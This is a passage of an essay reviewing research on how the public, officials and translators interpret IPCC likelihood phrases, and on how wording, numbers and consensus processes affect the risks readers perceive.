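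The study's main result, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net, was that 27% of the first group understood the IPCC's meaning correctly, compared with 40% of the group that saw numbers in the sentences. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a paper for an IPCC meeting on communication, explained that the first group also had the translation table. The 13-point gain is therefore an improvement on what the IPCC already does, and the gain over words with no guide might be larger.

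In all 25 samples, readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions. Adding numbers improved the readings in every sample, though by varying amounts. The gain was close to that of 2009, when the share of best estimates inside the IPCC's ranges rose from 47% to 59%. The Illinois volunteers started from a higher level, possibly because a university community is more used to this kind of language than the general public.

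*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) used the same survey to work out which probability ranges would fit readers' ordinary understanding of the phrases. Between 331 and 352 Americans had given their lowest, best and highest values for each phrase, shown outside any sentence. The researchers turned each person's three values into a curve showing how well each probability fitted the phrase, and averaged the curves for each phrase. They then assigned each probability to the phrase whose average curve was highest at that point.

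| Phrase | IPCC range | Range that fitted American readers |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% |

For these readers, a 45% chance counted as "likely". Ho and colleagues then checked the ranges against the British and Australian answers to the IPCC sentences. Only 27% of the British best estimates and 25% of the Australian ones fell inside the IPCC's ranges, even though respondents had the table available. With the American ranges, the figures rose to 50% and 45%. Part of this rise is mechanical, because a range of 75–100% will include more answers than one of 90–100% whatever people think the phrase means. But the rise also means that British and Australian respondents read the words more as Americans did than as the IPCC defined them.

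### What a regressive reading does to a finding

The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%, which leaves at most a 10% chance that the finding is wrong. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 75% would put that chance at 25%, at least two and a half times as high.

The probability a reader takes from the words can change a decision. For example, a report might call it very likely that a river will flood a town in the next twenty years, and say that the flood would cause $10 million of damage. The town can prevent all of it by spending $8 million on defences now. If the council takes "very likely" to mean 90%, the expected damage is $9 million and the defences are worth building. If it takes the phrase to mean 75%, the expected damage is $7.5 million, and a council that compares this with the cost will reject them.

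At the low end of the scale, readers overestimate the intended probability. If a report calls a $10 million flood "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%, the expected damage is at most $1 million. A council that reads the phrase as 33%, as the median volunteer did in 2009, will expect $3.3 million of damage and might spend $2 million on defences it doesn't need.

Regressive reading makes probable harms look less probable and improbable catastrophes look more probable, and both kinds of finding matter to governments. Budescu and colleagues worried that it would lead people to underestimate the problems the IPCC describes, which is right for harms the IPCC calls likely or very likely. But one of the IPCC sentences in their study called it very unlikely that the Atlantic's overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents, would change abruptly this century. Someone who reads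 that as a one in three chance is more alarmed than the IPCC intended.

### Severity and base rates

Readers interpret a probability word partly by considering the event it describes, including how bad that event would be. In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, Patt and Schrag (2003) tested this on 152 science undergraduates at Boston University, who each received one of four short questionnaires.

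Half the students played a television weather forecaster. Some learned that a powerful hurricane had a 10% chance of hitting the Boston area, and others that early snow flurries had a 10% chance of reaching the city. They chose one of the IPCC's seven phrases to describe that chance to viewers. The most common choice was "unlikely" in both cases, but students describing the hurricane chose stronger phrases, such as "medium likelihood" or "likely", more often than those describing the snow, and weaker phrases less often.

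The other half took the role of viewers. They heard that the hurricane or the snow was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and picked a probability range. The most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow.

Patt and Schrag argue that forecasters' exaggeration and their audience's discounting normally cancel out. A forecaster uses a stronger phrase for a dangerous event, and viewers expect some exaggeration, discount it, and end up near the right probability. An IPCC author who follows the likelihood scale can't exaggerate, because the phrase depends only on the probability. If readers keep discounting, they will underestimate the probability of the most damaging events.

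The experiment behind this argument is small, with about 38 students per questionnaire. Hurricanes and snow flurries differ in base rate, or how often they happen in general, as well as in severity. A student who thinks that hurricanes almost never hit Boston might pick a low range for that reason alone.

Earlier experiments, which Patt and Schrag summarise, show that base rates alone affect how people interpret a stated probability. People take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid. Windschitl and Weber found a similar effect even when people were given a number. They told some people that a traveller to Calcutta had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria, and told others the same about a traveller to Honolulu. The Calcutta group described the risk in stronger words and later remembered a higher percentage.

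Weber and Hilton tried to separate the effect of severity from that of base rates. They asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when using the same phrase about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. People gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions, presumably because serious conditions are usually rarer. When people were told that the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with severity but fell when the condition became life-threatening.

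Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, cite this experiment and a later one of their own as evidence that people read a phrase as a *higher* probability when the outcome is very bad than when it is neutral, which is the opposite of Patt and Schrag's conclusion. The disagreement isn't resolved. Severity seems to affect readings, but an author can't predict from these experiments whether a reader will raise or lower the probability of a catastrophe. The base rate effect is more consistent, and it leads readers to take lower probabilities from warnings about things that have rarely or never happened. This applies to AI acceleration if readers think of it as having no precedent.

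### Prior beliefs about climate change

Someone who doubts that humans are warming the planet may find it hard to accept that scientists are more than 90% sure of it, and may give an answer closer to their own view. The evidence for this is mixed. In 2009, Budescu and colleagues found no consistent pattern. On most of their scales of concern about the climate, people who scored higher gave higher readings of "very likely", but not of the other phrases. In the 2012 survey, readings varied with people's ideology and their views on climate change. The effect may have been easier to see there because a national sample contains a wider range of opinion than a university community does. Adding numbers helped people of all persuasions in 2012.

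Prior beliefs also affect the scores unevenly. A person who is certain that heat waves will become more frequent might answer 99% for "very likely", which counts as correct because it is above 90%. A doubter who answers 60% counts as wrong. If both are reporting their own opinions rather than interpreting the phrase, the scores show only the doubter's mistake, and the average answer moves towards the middle.

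Vague descriptions of an event can also change the probability readers take from a word. In the 2009 experiment, people assigned "likely" higher probabilities in a sentence about the "most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suspected that the vagueness of "most extreme" explained the difference, but acknowledged that the events differ in other ways, including severity.

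### Translation

The IPCC publishes its reports in the six official languages of the United Nations, so its words need to convey the same probabilities in Chinese or Arabic as in English. Harris and colleagues tested this by comparing 110 first-year psychology students at University College London with 84 students at Shandong Normal University in China. The students saw the IPCC's seven phrases one at a time, without climate sentences or a table of their numerical meanings, and gave the probability that an expert would mean by each. The Chinese students saw the phrases from the IPCC's own Chinese translation of its 2007 report.

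The Chinese report mistranslated "unlikely" as *bù kěnéng*, which literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave the phrase a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues therefore added a better translation and used it in their comparison.

The Chinese students' readings were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 32 points for the British students. The median Chinese student took "virtually certain" to mean 86.5%, "very likely" to mean 70% and "likely" to mean 50%, the same as "about as likely as not". Only 6% of the Chinese students put all seven phrases in the right order. Of the 110 British students, 37% got the order right, and only two gave a number inside the IPCC's range for every phrase.

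Chinese readers who take "likely" to mean 50% might not be misunderstanding the word, which the IPCC translates as *kěnéng*. If *bù kěnéng* ("not *kěnéng*") means "impossible", then *kěnéng* on its own is close to "possible", and possible things don't have to be probable. Harris and colleagues cite earlier research in which Chinese speakers used the word for probabilities from 20% to 95%.

Students at two universities might differ in ways that have nothing to do with language, so Harris and colleagues repeated the study with 80 people in Hyde Park, London, and 105 in a park in Jinan, China. The Chinese medians were nearly the same as before, at 80% for "virtually certain", 70% for "very likely" and 50% for "likely". The results differed at the bottom of the scale, where British answers for "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" were closer to 50% than the Chinese ones. One British participant,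 thinking aloud, said she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded very positive.

Harris and colleagues couldn't tell whether the differences came from the translation or from wider cultural habits. Giving the phrases to people fluent in both languages could test this. Either way, the remedy is to state the numbers, since "greater than 90%" means the same in every language. In the 2014 study, readings from different countries were more alike when the numbers appeared in the sentence.

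### How much is misunderstanding?

Some regression toward 50% would appear even if nobody misunderstood the words. The IPCC's range for "very likely" is 90–100%, so a careless answer can fall far below the range but not above it. Suppose 80 out of 100 readers understand the term and answer 92%, while the other 20 aren't paying attention and answer at random, averaging 50%. The overall mean is about 84%, which is below the IPCC's range.

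The most quoted figures are the public's mean readings, which Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives as 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely". These means could arise because everyone is slightly wrong or because some people understand the terms and others guess. Medians are less sensitive to guesses. The 2009 median for "very likely" was a fairly respectable 86%, but the median for "very unlikely" was still 33%, which a few careless answers can't explain.

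A bigger problem is that readers might be answering a different question from the one the researchers asked. One group in the 2014 study saw phrases with their meanings printed beside them, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)". Someone in that group who answers 75% hasn't misunderstood the phrase, yet 60% of the group's answers were outside the printed ranges. Printing the numbers only cut the wrong answers from 73% to 60%, and most of the rest must have some other cause, such as inattention, difficulty with percentages or disbelief.

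Budescu accepts this possibility. He told Verma and colleagues that although his team had stressed that it wasn't asking for people's opinions, some participants may not have been able to suppress them. If so, the 27% figure is a poor measure of how many people understand the IPCC's vocabulary, and better wording won't bring it close to 100%.

This would not always be a failure of communication, either. A reader who starts out thinking a claim is 50% likely to be true, and who trusts the IPCC fairly well but not completely, might reasonably settle on 75%. She understands what the IPCC meant but only partly believes it. Writers can't fix that by changing the wording, and probably shouldn't try.

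But vocabulary also affects the readings. Harris and colleagues used no climate sentences, so opinions about the climate could not have influenced the answers, and the readings were still regressive. In the 2009 experiment, each person's numbers for a phrase stayed much the same from one sentence to another, as we would expect if people were reporting what the phrase means to them rather than their beliefs about each claim. So the words do mislead readers, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Researchers could measure how much less by asking each person, for every sentence, what probability the authors meant and what probability the person would give.

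### Do officials read the words differently?

The IPCC's summaries are for policymakers, but these experiments used students, park visitors and the general public. Officials might interpret the words more accurately, because they read such reports for a living and have advisers who know the scale. Patt and Schrag thought that highly trained people might show less bias than their undergraduates.

Some indirect evidence suggests that expertise helps. In the 2018 survey of IPCC contributors, half or nearly half of the answers for "likely" and "very unlikely" fell inside the IPCC's ranges when confidence was high, compared with 16% and 7.5% for the Illinois volunteers who had the table. The comparison is rough because the surveys differed in several ways, including the confidence levels attached to the phrases. But about half the answers from people who help write the reports still fell outside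 the ranges, so we shouldn't expect ministers to interpret most of the phrases correctly.

Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each probability from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10, matched eight phrases used by the American and British agencies. They compared the answers with those of 27 British analysts who had done a similar task. On average, both groups put the phrases in the order the agencies intended, though many individual analysts may have ordered them differently. Analysts also write estimates more than they act on them, so the people who do act on them may read the phrases differently.

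For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 people in person at the 2015 climate conference in Paris to see how policymakers change their minds in response to scientific forecasts. The participants came from more than 100 countries. More than half were climate negotiators, eight of whom led their countries' delegations. The interviewers first asked participants how probable they thought various amounts of warming by 2100 were, and then showed them the projections of climate models.

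The policymakers revised their expectations towards the projections less than a group of European business students did, although the two groups started with similar expectations. The policymakers revised theirs more when they saw the estimates of individual models as well as the overall range, but the format made no difference to the students. Bosetti and colleagues concluded that researchers should test such displays on the people who will use them.

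This experiment used numbers and graphs, so it doesn't show how a negotiator reads "very likely". But it weakens the assumption that officials will respond to a format as students do, and it suggests that even a policymaker who correctly understands a probability may not adopt it.

People who misread a probability word don't usually notice, so a lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood it. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", in which everyone assumes that others understand a phrase as they do. Nobody on Kent's board objected to "serious possibility" until he asked them for odds. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped to draft a 2014 IPCC summary, nevertheless told Verma and colleagues that the officials from 195 countries at its launch understood the descriptions of probability, and that none had raised a serious objection. Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated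 an IPCC chapter on risk and uncertainty, disagreed and thought that the IPCC should consider the 2014 study carefully.

There seems to be no published experiment in which ministers, negotiators or senior civil servants say what probabilities they take from the IPCC's words. The studies of the public also need repeating. Apart from the 2018 survey of contributors, published in 2022, there seems to have been no large test of the IPCC's likelihood terms since 2020. The three studies by Budescu's group used sentences from a 2007 report. The phrases have appeared in a great deal of news coverage since then, and readers may have learned what they mean or become used to ignoring them. Also, almost all of these experiments record only the number a reader gives. Patt and Schrag worked out how misreading a probability would lead people to buy too little insurance, but they didn't test this by offering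 anyone insurance.

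## Which wording and formats readers understand better

An author who thinks an event has about a 20% chance can call it "unlikely", say there is "a small chance" of it, or give the number. The experiments in the previous section compared wordings by the probability readers inferred from them. But two readers can infer the same probability and still disagree about whether to prepare for the event or how good the science behind it is. Researchers have therefore also measured what people pay attention to, what they decide and whom they trust.

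### "Unlikely" or "a small chance"

Psychologists call the first difference between these phrases directionality, meaning whether a phrase draws attention to the event happening or not happening. They usually test it by asking people to finish a sentence. People tend to complete "There is a chance of a flood, because…" with a reason for a flood, such as heavy rain, and "A flood is unlikely, because…" with a reason against one. The IPCC's likelihood scale uses a form of "unlikely" for every range that lies entirely below 50%.

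*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reported eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In the first, 301 UK residents each saw one of four phrases, chosen at random, in each of four tasks. They gave the probability the phrase conveyed and picked a reason to complete a sentence about a flood. They also imagined a televised discussion in which a climate scientist used the phrase about a 3 °C temperature rise, and judged whether she agreed with her colleagues. Finally, they looked at a graph of projected sea levels and chose the rise that best completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise by… metres".

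| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the flood | Thought the scientist disagreed | Chose a rise outside the projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 19% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

The differences between the probabilities were small enough to be chance, but the differences in the other columns are large. "A small probability" is less positive than it looks, since 43% of people gave a reason against the flood happening.

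The researchers repeated the last task with 481 people and a simpler chart, which showed 200 model results between 50 and 90 cm. For "unlikely", 60% of people chose a rise that none of the models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". Most of them had read the chart correctly, and their answers were reasonable, because a rise that no model produces is certainly unlikely and the IPCC's range for the word starts at 0%. But an author who uses "unlikely" for a rise that a fifth of the models predict should expect many readers to picture one that no model predicts. When asked for a number, the same people put "unlikely" at 24% on average, so asking only for numbers would not have revealed this problem.

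Directionality also affected how much support people thought a forecast had. In the third experiment, 414 people read newspaper headlines and estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with them. For the headline about warming in Australia, estimates were 1.17 standard deviations higher for "a small possibility" than for "unlikely". People also thought the forecast had better evidence behind it when it was worded as "a small possibility". For the headline about declining rainfall in Africa, the gap in agreement was only 0.21 standard deviations, and the gap in perceived evidence was small enough to be chance.

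The fifth experiment tested whether the IPCC's name would remove the effect. It also included a purely numerical version. The 802 participants, matched to the UK population on age, gender and politics, each read one forecast about warming under medium emissions.

| What people read | Scientists out of 100 they thought would agree | Thought it drew attention to 3 °C being reached |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% |
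| Small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
| Likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

The numerical version had a similar effect to the positive phrase. Rewording the sentence to say what is likely, as IPCC authors often do, didn't help when the new sentence contained "not". The wording changed how much agreement readers perceived, but all four groups were about equally worried about climate change.

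The agreement question is ambiguous, though. Someone who believes that scientists expect 3 °C of warming will think that few of them would endorse "it is unlikely", because she thinks the sentence is wrong. Her low estimate of agreement then reflects what she thinks scientists believe about the climate, and isn't a sign that the word "unlikely" makes science look divided. The sixth experiment, with 873 people, fits this reading. The wording affected perceived agreement most when the forecast was for less warming than people expected, and had little or no effect when it was for more. So "unlikely" may hurt a forecast's credibility less when readers already find the forecast far-fetched, as they might with a dramatic acceleration of AI.

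Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases for improbable outcomes that have scientific support. They would keep "unlikely" for claims readers can safely disregard, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. They haven't yet tested climate scientists or policymakers.

### Do positive phrases lead to better decisions?

Three of the same researchers had studied decisions five years earlier. For *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020) wrote positive versions of the IPCC's lower terms, such as "a very small probability" for "very unlikely". They tested both sets on 196 Americans and 198 British students to check that they conveyed similar probabilities. The only clear exception was that the British students gave higher numbers for "evenly likely" than for "about as likely as not".

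Then 55 people from a university played a landslide expert and decided, 48 times each, whether to evacuate an area. Each time, they saw a forecast such as "unlikely" or "a small probability", chose, and learned whether a landslide had happened. They gained 20 points for a correct evacuation and nothing for correctly staying. They lost 5 points for an unnecessary evacuation and 50 for staying when a landslide came. The computer set the true chance at the top of each IPCC range, so a landslide followed an "unlikely" forecast about 33% of the time.

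| | Negative phrases | Positive phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to evacuate before a landslide | 11% | 6% |
| Evacuated unnecessarily | 17% | 31% |
| All wrong decisions | 28% | 37% |

Players made more mistakes with the positive phrases but scored more points, because those mistakes carried smaller penalties. Multiplying the error rates by the penalties gives an average loss of about 6.4 points per decision with the negative phrases and 4.6 with the positive ones. Under these rules, evacuating is the better choice whenever the chance of a landslide is above about 7%, so a phrase that makes people cautious was bound to raise scores. If the penalties had been reversed, with 50 points lost for a false alarm and 5 for a missed landslide, the same decisions would have lost an average of 9.1 points with the negative phrases and 15.8 with the positive ones.

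So positive phrases push readers towards acting, which helps only if acting is the right response. Juanchich and colleagues accept this and suggest choosing phrases according to which mistake would be worse. They think organisations that want action on climate change should use positive phrases, and that negative ones may be better in criminal justice, where a false conviction is worse than a missed one. That advice is awkward for a body meant to inform governments without telling them what to do, because choosing the phrase would settle part of the policy question. They also mention combining the two ("it is unlikely but there is a small probability that…"), which is cumbersome but less slanted.

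### Words, numbers or both

Budescu gave the IPCC three recommendations in 2016, based on the experiments described in the previous section. He would keep the seven main phrases of the likelihood scale but change how authors define and print them:

1. Redraw the ranges to match what the public takes the words to mean, and make them meet without overlapping, so that each probability belongs to one phrase only.
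2. Print a numerical range every time one of the phrases appears.
3. Let authors narrow the range if the evidence allows. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, a team with better evidence could write "likely (65–75%)".

Printing the numerical range beside each probability word has the best support. Budescu's group found gains in all 25 of its national samples, and the evidence is similar for the words in the American intelligence directive. When readers saw the directive's range in brackets beside each word, their interpretations matched it 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% when they had no guide.

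The first recommendation is based on Ho and colleagues' finding that ranges drawn from American readers fit better, but widening the outer ranges makes their phrases less precise. If "very likely" covers 75–100%, a finding with a 76% chance gets the same phrase as one with a 99% chance. The third recommendation would mostly fix this if authors followed it. No single set of ranges would suit all readers, since Chinese students put "likely" at 50%. A new scale would also make findings harder to compare with those in earlier reports, as the IPCC's change to its ranges between 2001 and 2007 did. None of these problems affects the second recommendation, which the IPCC could adopt now with its present scale.

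Putting the word before the number might still mislead readers. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018) used the sea-level type of task to compare "unlikely (20% likelihood)" with "20% likelihood (unlikely)". People still often chose outcomes beyond anything in the data when the word came first, and did so less when the number came first. Budescu's experiments always put the word first and mostly had people estimate probabilities, so they couldn't detect this. An author who wants to use both a word and a number could write "a 10–33% chance (unlikely)", or use a positive phrase with the range after it.

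### How much precision is worth keeping

A range helps readers understand what the author meant, but it discards information if the author had a narrower range in mind. People who work on foreign policy often say the extra detail is arbitrary. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this claim with forecasts from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament.

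Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts into a few broad categories like those that common probability phrases stand for, including the phrases recommended to intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the detail it removed was not arbitrary.

Forecasters often measure error by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term is unavoidable, and rounding *p* to *f* adds the second.

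If a report describes three events with chances of 2%, 15% and 30% as "unlikely", and a reader takes each chance to be about 17%, the middle of the IPCC's range for that word, the expected error barely changes for the 15% event and rises by about 8% for the 30% event. It more than doubles for the 2% event, from 0.020 to 0.042.

Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which publishes forecasts of mass atrocities, that precision improved accuracy, especially for very rare events. His colleague Barbara Mellers added that the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters lose the most from broad categories. Both points matter for consensus assessments, which report experts' judgements, often about improbable disasters.

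The result may not transfer to every subject. A tournament can score only questions that have clear answers before it ends, and its forecasters get feedback as the answers arrive. An expert who puts the chance of some development in 2040 at 37% has had no such practice, and the last digit may well be noise. The expert could give a range instead, such as 25–50%. Friedman and colleagues want foreign policy writers to keep their verbal descriptions and add numerical estimates.

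Dhami and Mandel (2021) argue in *Words or numbers?* that intelligence agencies should reconsider their standard lists of probability phrases and use numbers. Almost all intelligence organisations adopted such lists after the intelligence failure that preceded the 2003 Iraq war. Dhami and Mandel concede that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that readers with weak numeracy may misunderstand them, but they expect training to reduce both problems. Training can't do as much for words, because vagueness is part of their meaning.

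### When readers combine several forecasts

A minister may read that something is "likely" in a national assessment and again in an international one. *Combining Probability Forecasts*, by Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig, examines how people combine two forecasts, using eight studies with 7,334 participants. People who got two numerical forecasts mostly averaged them, so they took two forecasts of 60% to mean 60%. People who got the same forecast in words were more likely to treat the second as adding to the first, so they took two "likely" forecasts to mean "very likely".

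In one study, people read that two financial advisers both thought a share price was "rather likely" to rise, 7 on a 10-point scale. More than 29% of them then chose 8, 9 or 10 for their own forecast, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Gaertig works. About 10% of those who saw numbers instead of words went higher than the advisers. People were therefore nearly three times as likely to go higher when the forecasts were in words, though most still didn't. The pattern also appeared when people bet money on a football game.

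Mislavsky and Gaertig thought that combining forecasts above 50% raises people's estimates and combining forecasts below 50% lowers them. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, suspected that the effect came from directionality, meaning whether a phrase is positive or negative, because "likely" is both positive and above 50%, and "unlikely" is both negative and below it. They separated direction from probability by adding a positive phrase below 50% ("a chance", which people put at 42%) and a negative phrase above it ("not completely certain", 52%). In their first study, 597 people rated the probability of a share price rise on a 10-point scale after one analyst's forecast, and again after a second analyst gave the same forecast.

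| Both analysts' forecast | Change in rating after the second analyst |
|---|---|
| Rather likely | +1.01 |
| A chance | +0.86 |
| 60–70% | +0.50 |
| 30–40% | +0.55 |
| Not completely certain | −0.52 |
| Rather unlikely | −0.66 |

Positive phrases raised readers' estimates and negative phrases lowered them. Numbers weren't entirely neutral either, because two forecasts of 30–40% made the rise seem more probable. So if two reports both mention "a small chance" of a disaster, readers may end up more worried than either set of authors, and less worried if both reports call it "unlikely".

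Combining two forecasts into a higher one is sometimes right. Suppose you and two experts all start out thinking an event has an even chance. The experts study completely separate evidence, and each arrives at 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both experts studied the same evidence, the second forecast adds little, and your estimate should stay near 70%.

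In 2024, Strueder and Windschitl's *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* tested whether people recognise this difference. Participants estimated a tennis pair's chances from two scouts' forecasts. Either each scout had watched a different player, or both had watched both players. Participants moved further towards certainty when the scouts had separate evidence, as they should. They also moved further when the forecasts used words rather than numbers, whether or not the evidence was separate. But the design made the source of each forecast unusually obvious, and in earlier research people mostly ignored overlaps in advisors' evidence.

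Two panels assessing the same subject in the same year will read mostly the same papers, so readers should usually average their probability estimates. Readers are less likely to do this when the estimates are given in words rather than numbers. Authors could help by stating which other assessments share their evidence.

Disagreement can also be harder to notice when estimates are given in words. In another study, Teigen and colleagues told people about two analysts with different views of the same shares. People rated the analysts as mostly in agreement when one saw "a chance" of profit and the other thought it "rather likely", but as mostly in disagreement when they gave 30–40% and 60–70%. Members of Kent's board likewise agreed on "serious possibility" while meaning different odds by it. A panel that wants to know whether its members agree should ask them for numbers before it chooses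 a word.

### Whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Some authors worry that readers will think less of experts who admit doubt. Juanchich and colleagues cite research on both sides, including studies in which people took expressions of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. They also cite an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines in which openness about the drawbacks made people less willing to accept the vaccine but more trusting.

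The format seems to account for some of the disagreement. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, one on the BBC News website, in which people read statistics with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range around the figure reduced trust little or not at all. A verbal statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it somewhat more, though not by much. The statistics described present facts, such as unemployment, so the results may not hold for forecasts.

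Howe and colleagues (2019) gave a national sample of Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Readers trusted the scientists more when the prediction came with both a best and a worst case, but not when it came with the worst case alone. The gain disappeared when the text added that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable. When an assessment can't quantify the full effects, it should still say so, but it can't count on gaining trust by doing so.

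When an improbable event happens, the public may judge a forecaster who said "unlikely" more harshly than one who said "20%", though both were equally right. Jenkins and colleagues compared words, numbers and combinations of them in this situation, and the loss of credibility was consistently smallest for forecasters who had used numbers. A single figure and a range worked about equally well. Directionality probably explains part of the difference, since "unlikely" sounds like a prediction that the event won't happen. In the landslide study, people who imagined casualties after a decision not to evacuate also blamed the expert less, and trusted her more, if her forecast had used a positive phrase.

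The advantage depends on the outcome. In later experiments, people rated the forecaster who had used words as more credible when an improbable event didn't happen, presumably because "unlikely" had suggested that it wouldn't. Most improbable events don't happen, so authors who want to look good most of the time have a reason to write "unlikely", even though a number would better preserve the public's trust after a disaster.

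### The case for words alone

The main argument for using only words is that numbers suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Budescu reports that this is why most people avoid exact figures when they describe uncertainty. An expert who has only a rough sense that something could happen may feel that writing "20%" would be dishonest, and she may be right.

The results above partly answer this. An author can show imprecision with a wide range, and in the 2009 experiment people who saw wider ranges gave wider ones themselves. A probability word tends to let each reader supply a different estimate, which may be quite precise, rather than convey a rough one. The tournament also showed that seemingly arbitrary detail can carry information.

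But numbers do affect how solid a claim seems. In the 2025 study, people thought 62 out of 100 scientists would agree with a forecast of "10–33%" and only 42 with "unlikely". This effect is useful when the science is good, but if the range came from a handful of people guessing, it would make the guess look better founded than it is. Printing the basis of the estimate beside it, for instance "10–33%, from a survey of 40 specialists who disagreed widely", is a better remedy than removing the number, although the experiments described here didn't test this.

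*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) used survey experiments with national security professionals to test whether numerical probabilities distort decisions. Professionals who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, although critics had feared that numbers would make decision makers reckless. But having to give numbers in their own estimates made the professionals more overconfident, and the weakest forecasters were affected most. The risk therefore lies more with the people who write the estimates than with those who read them, and an assessment body could reduce it by training its authors and scoring their past forecasts.

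## How a consensus process can understate a risk

Defined probability words and printed ranges help only if the underlying probability reflects what the panel's members believe. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that scientists tend to publish milder conclusions than their evidence supports, and that this tendency may be stronger when they write assessments together. They call it erring on the side of least drama.

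### The hypothesis

Brysse and colleagues hypothesize that scientists demand more evidence for surprising, dramatic or alarming conclusions than for milder or more widely accepted ones. On this view, when the evidence allows several conclusions, scientists lean towards the milder ones and so underestimate harm more often than they overestimate it. They describe this as a general tendency, with exceptions among individuals. Their evidence comes from comparisons of IPCC projections with later measurements, and from interviews and case histories.

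The paper does not formally define "drama", but its examples include a very large loss of ozone, a very large rise in sea level and a meteorite that wipes out more than half of all species. Such outcomes provoke emotion, which most scientists feel is out of place in their work.

Brysse and colleagues think scientists' norms of objectivity, restraint, moderation and dispassion produce the bias without anyone intending it, and they write that their hypothesis is "not meant as a criticism of scientists". The climate scientist James Hansen had earlier blamed "scientific reticence", including a wish to avoid being wrong. Brysse and colleagues reply that this wish alone would make scientists worry about errors in both directions, whereas scientists seem to worry more about predicting too much.

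To show that the norms have an effect even without political pressure, they use the debate in the 1980s and 1990s over what killed the dinosaurs. Many geologists resisted the meteorite explanation because it seemed too spectacular, although no industry or party had a stake in the answer. But an ancient extinction is surprising without being a warning, so this case shows resistance to surprise rather than to alarm. Scientists who simply dislike surprises would also resist a finding that the planet will warm far less than expected. Their errors would run consistently in the milder direction only if they also resisted alarm.

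### A higher standard of proof

Scientists are often right to ask for more evidence when a claim is surprising. Suppose they give one claim a 50% chance of being true and another a 5% chance, and then get results for each that are ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability of the first claim rises to about 91% and that of the second to about 34%, so they would be right to accept the first and hold back on the second.

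Scientists err on the side of least drama if they initially consider an alarming claim and a milder one equally likely but still require more evidence for the alarming one. Requiring more evidence would be reasonable if they had thought the alarming claim less likely from the start. An outsider can rarely tell which is the case, because scientists seldom write down what they believed before they saw the evidence.

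A panel that reasons correctly can still understate a risk if it publishes only the conclusions it accepts. It may leave out a 34% chance of a disaster, which matters to a government even though the disaster probably won't happen. *Uncertainty* warns that knowledge that doesn't fit the IPCC's rating scales tends not to become a "key finding".

### The Arctic ozone warning of 1992

Scientists may also understate a risk because they fear being called alarmist, and Brysse and colleagues illustrate this with a warning from NASA. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then widely used in refrigerators, carry chlorine into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light. Most of this chlorine stays in compounds that don't attack ozone. But below about −78 °C, thin clouds form over the poles, and reactions on the cloud particles turn the chlorine into reactive forms. When sunlight returns,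 these quickly destroy ozone, causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, which British scientists identified in 1985.

In the winter of 1991–92, NASA and its partners sent aircraft over the Arctic to see whether the same could happen there, closer to large populations. By the third week of January they had measured 1,500 parts per trillion of chlorine monoxide, a reactive form of chlorine, according to *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (Levi, 1992), a news article in the American Institute of Physics' magazine. A normal summer value at middle latitudes is about 20. Over large areas, there was enough chlorine monoxide to destroy at least 1% of the ozone per day.

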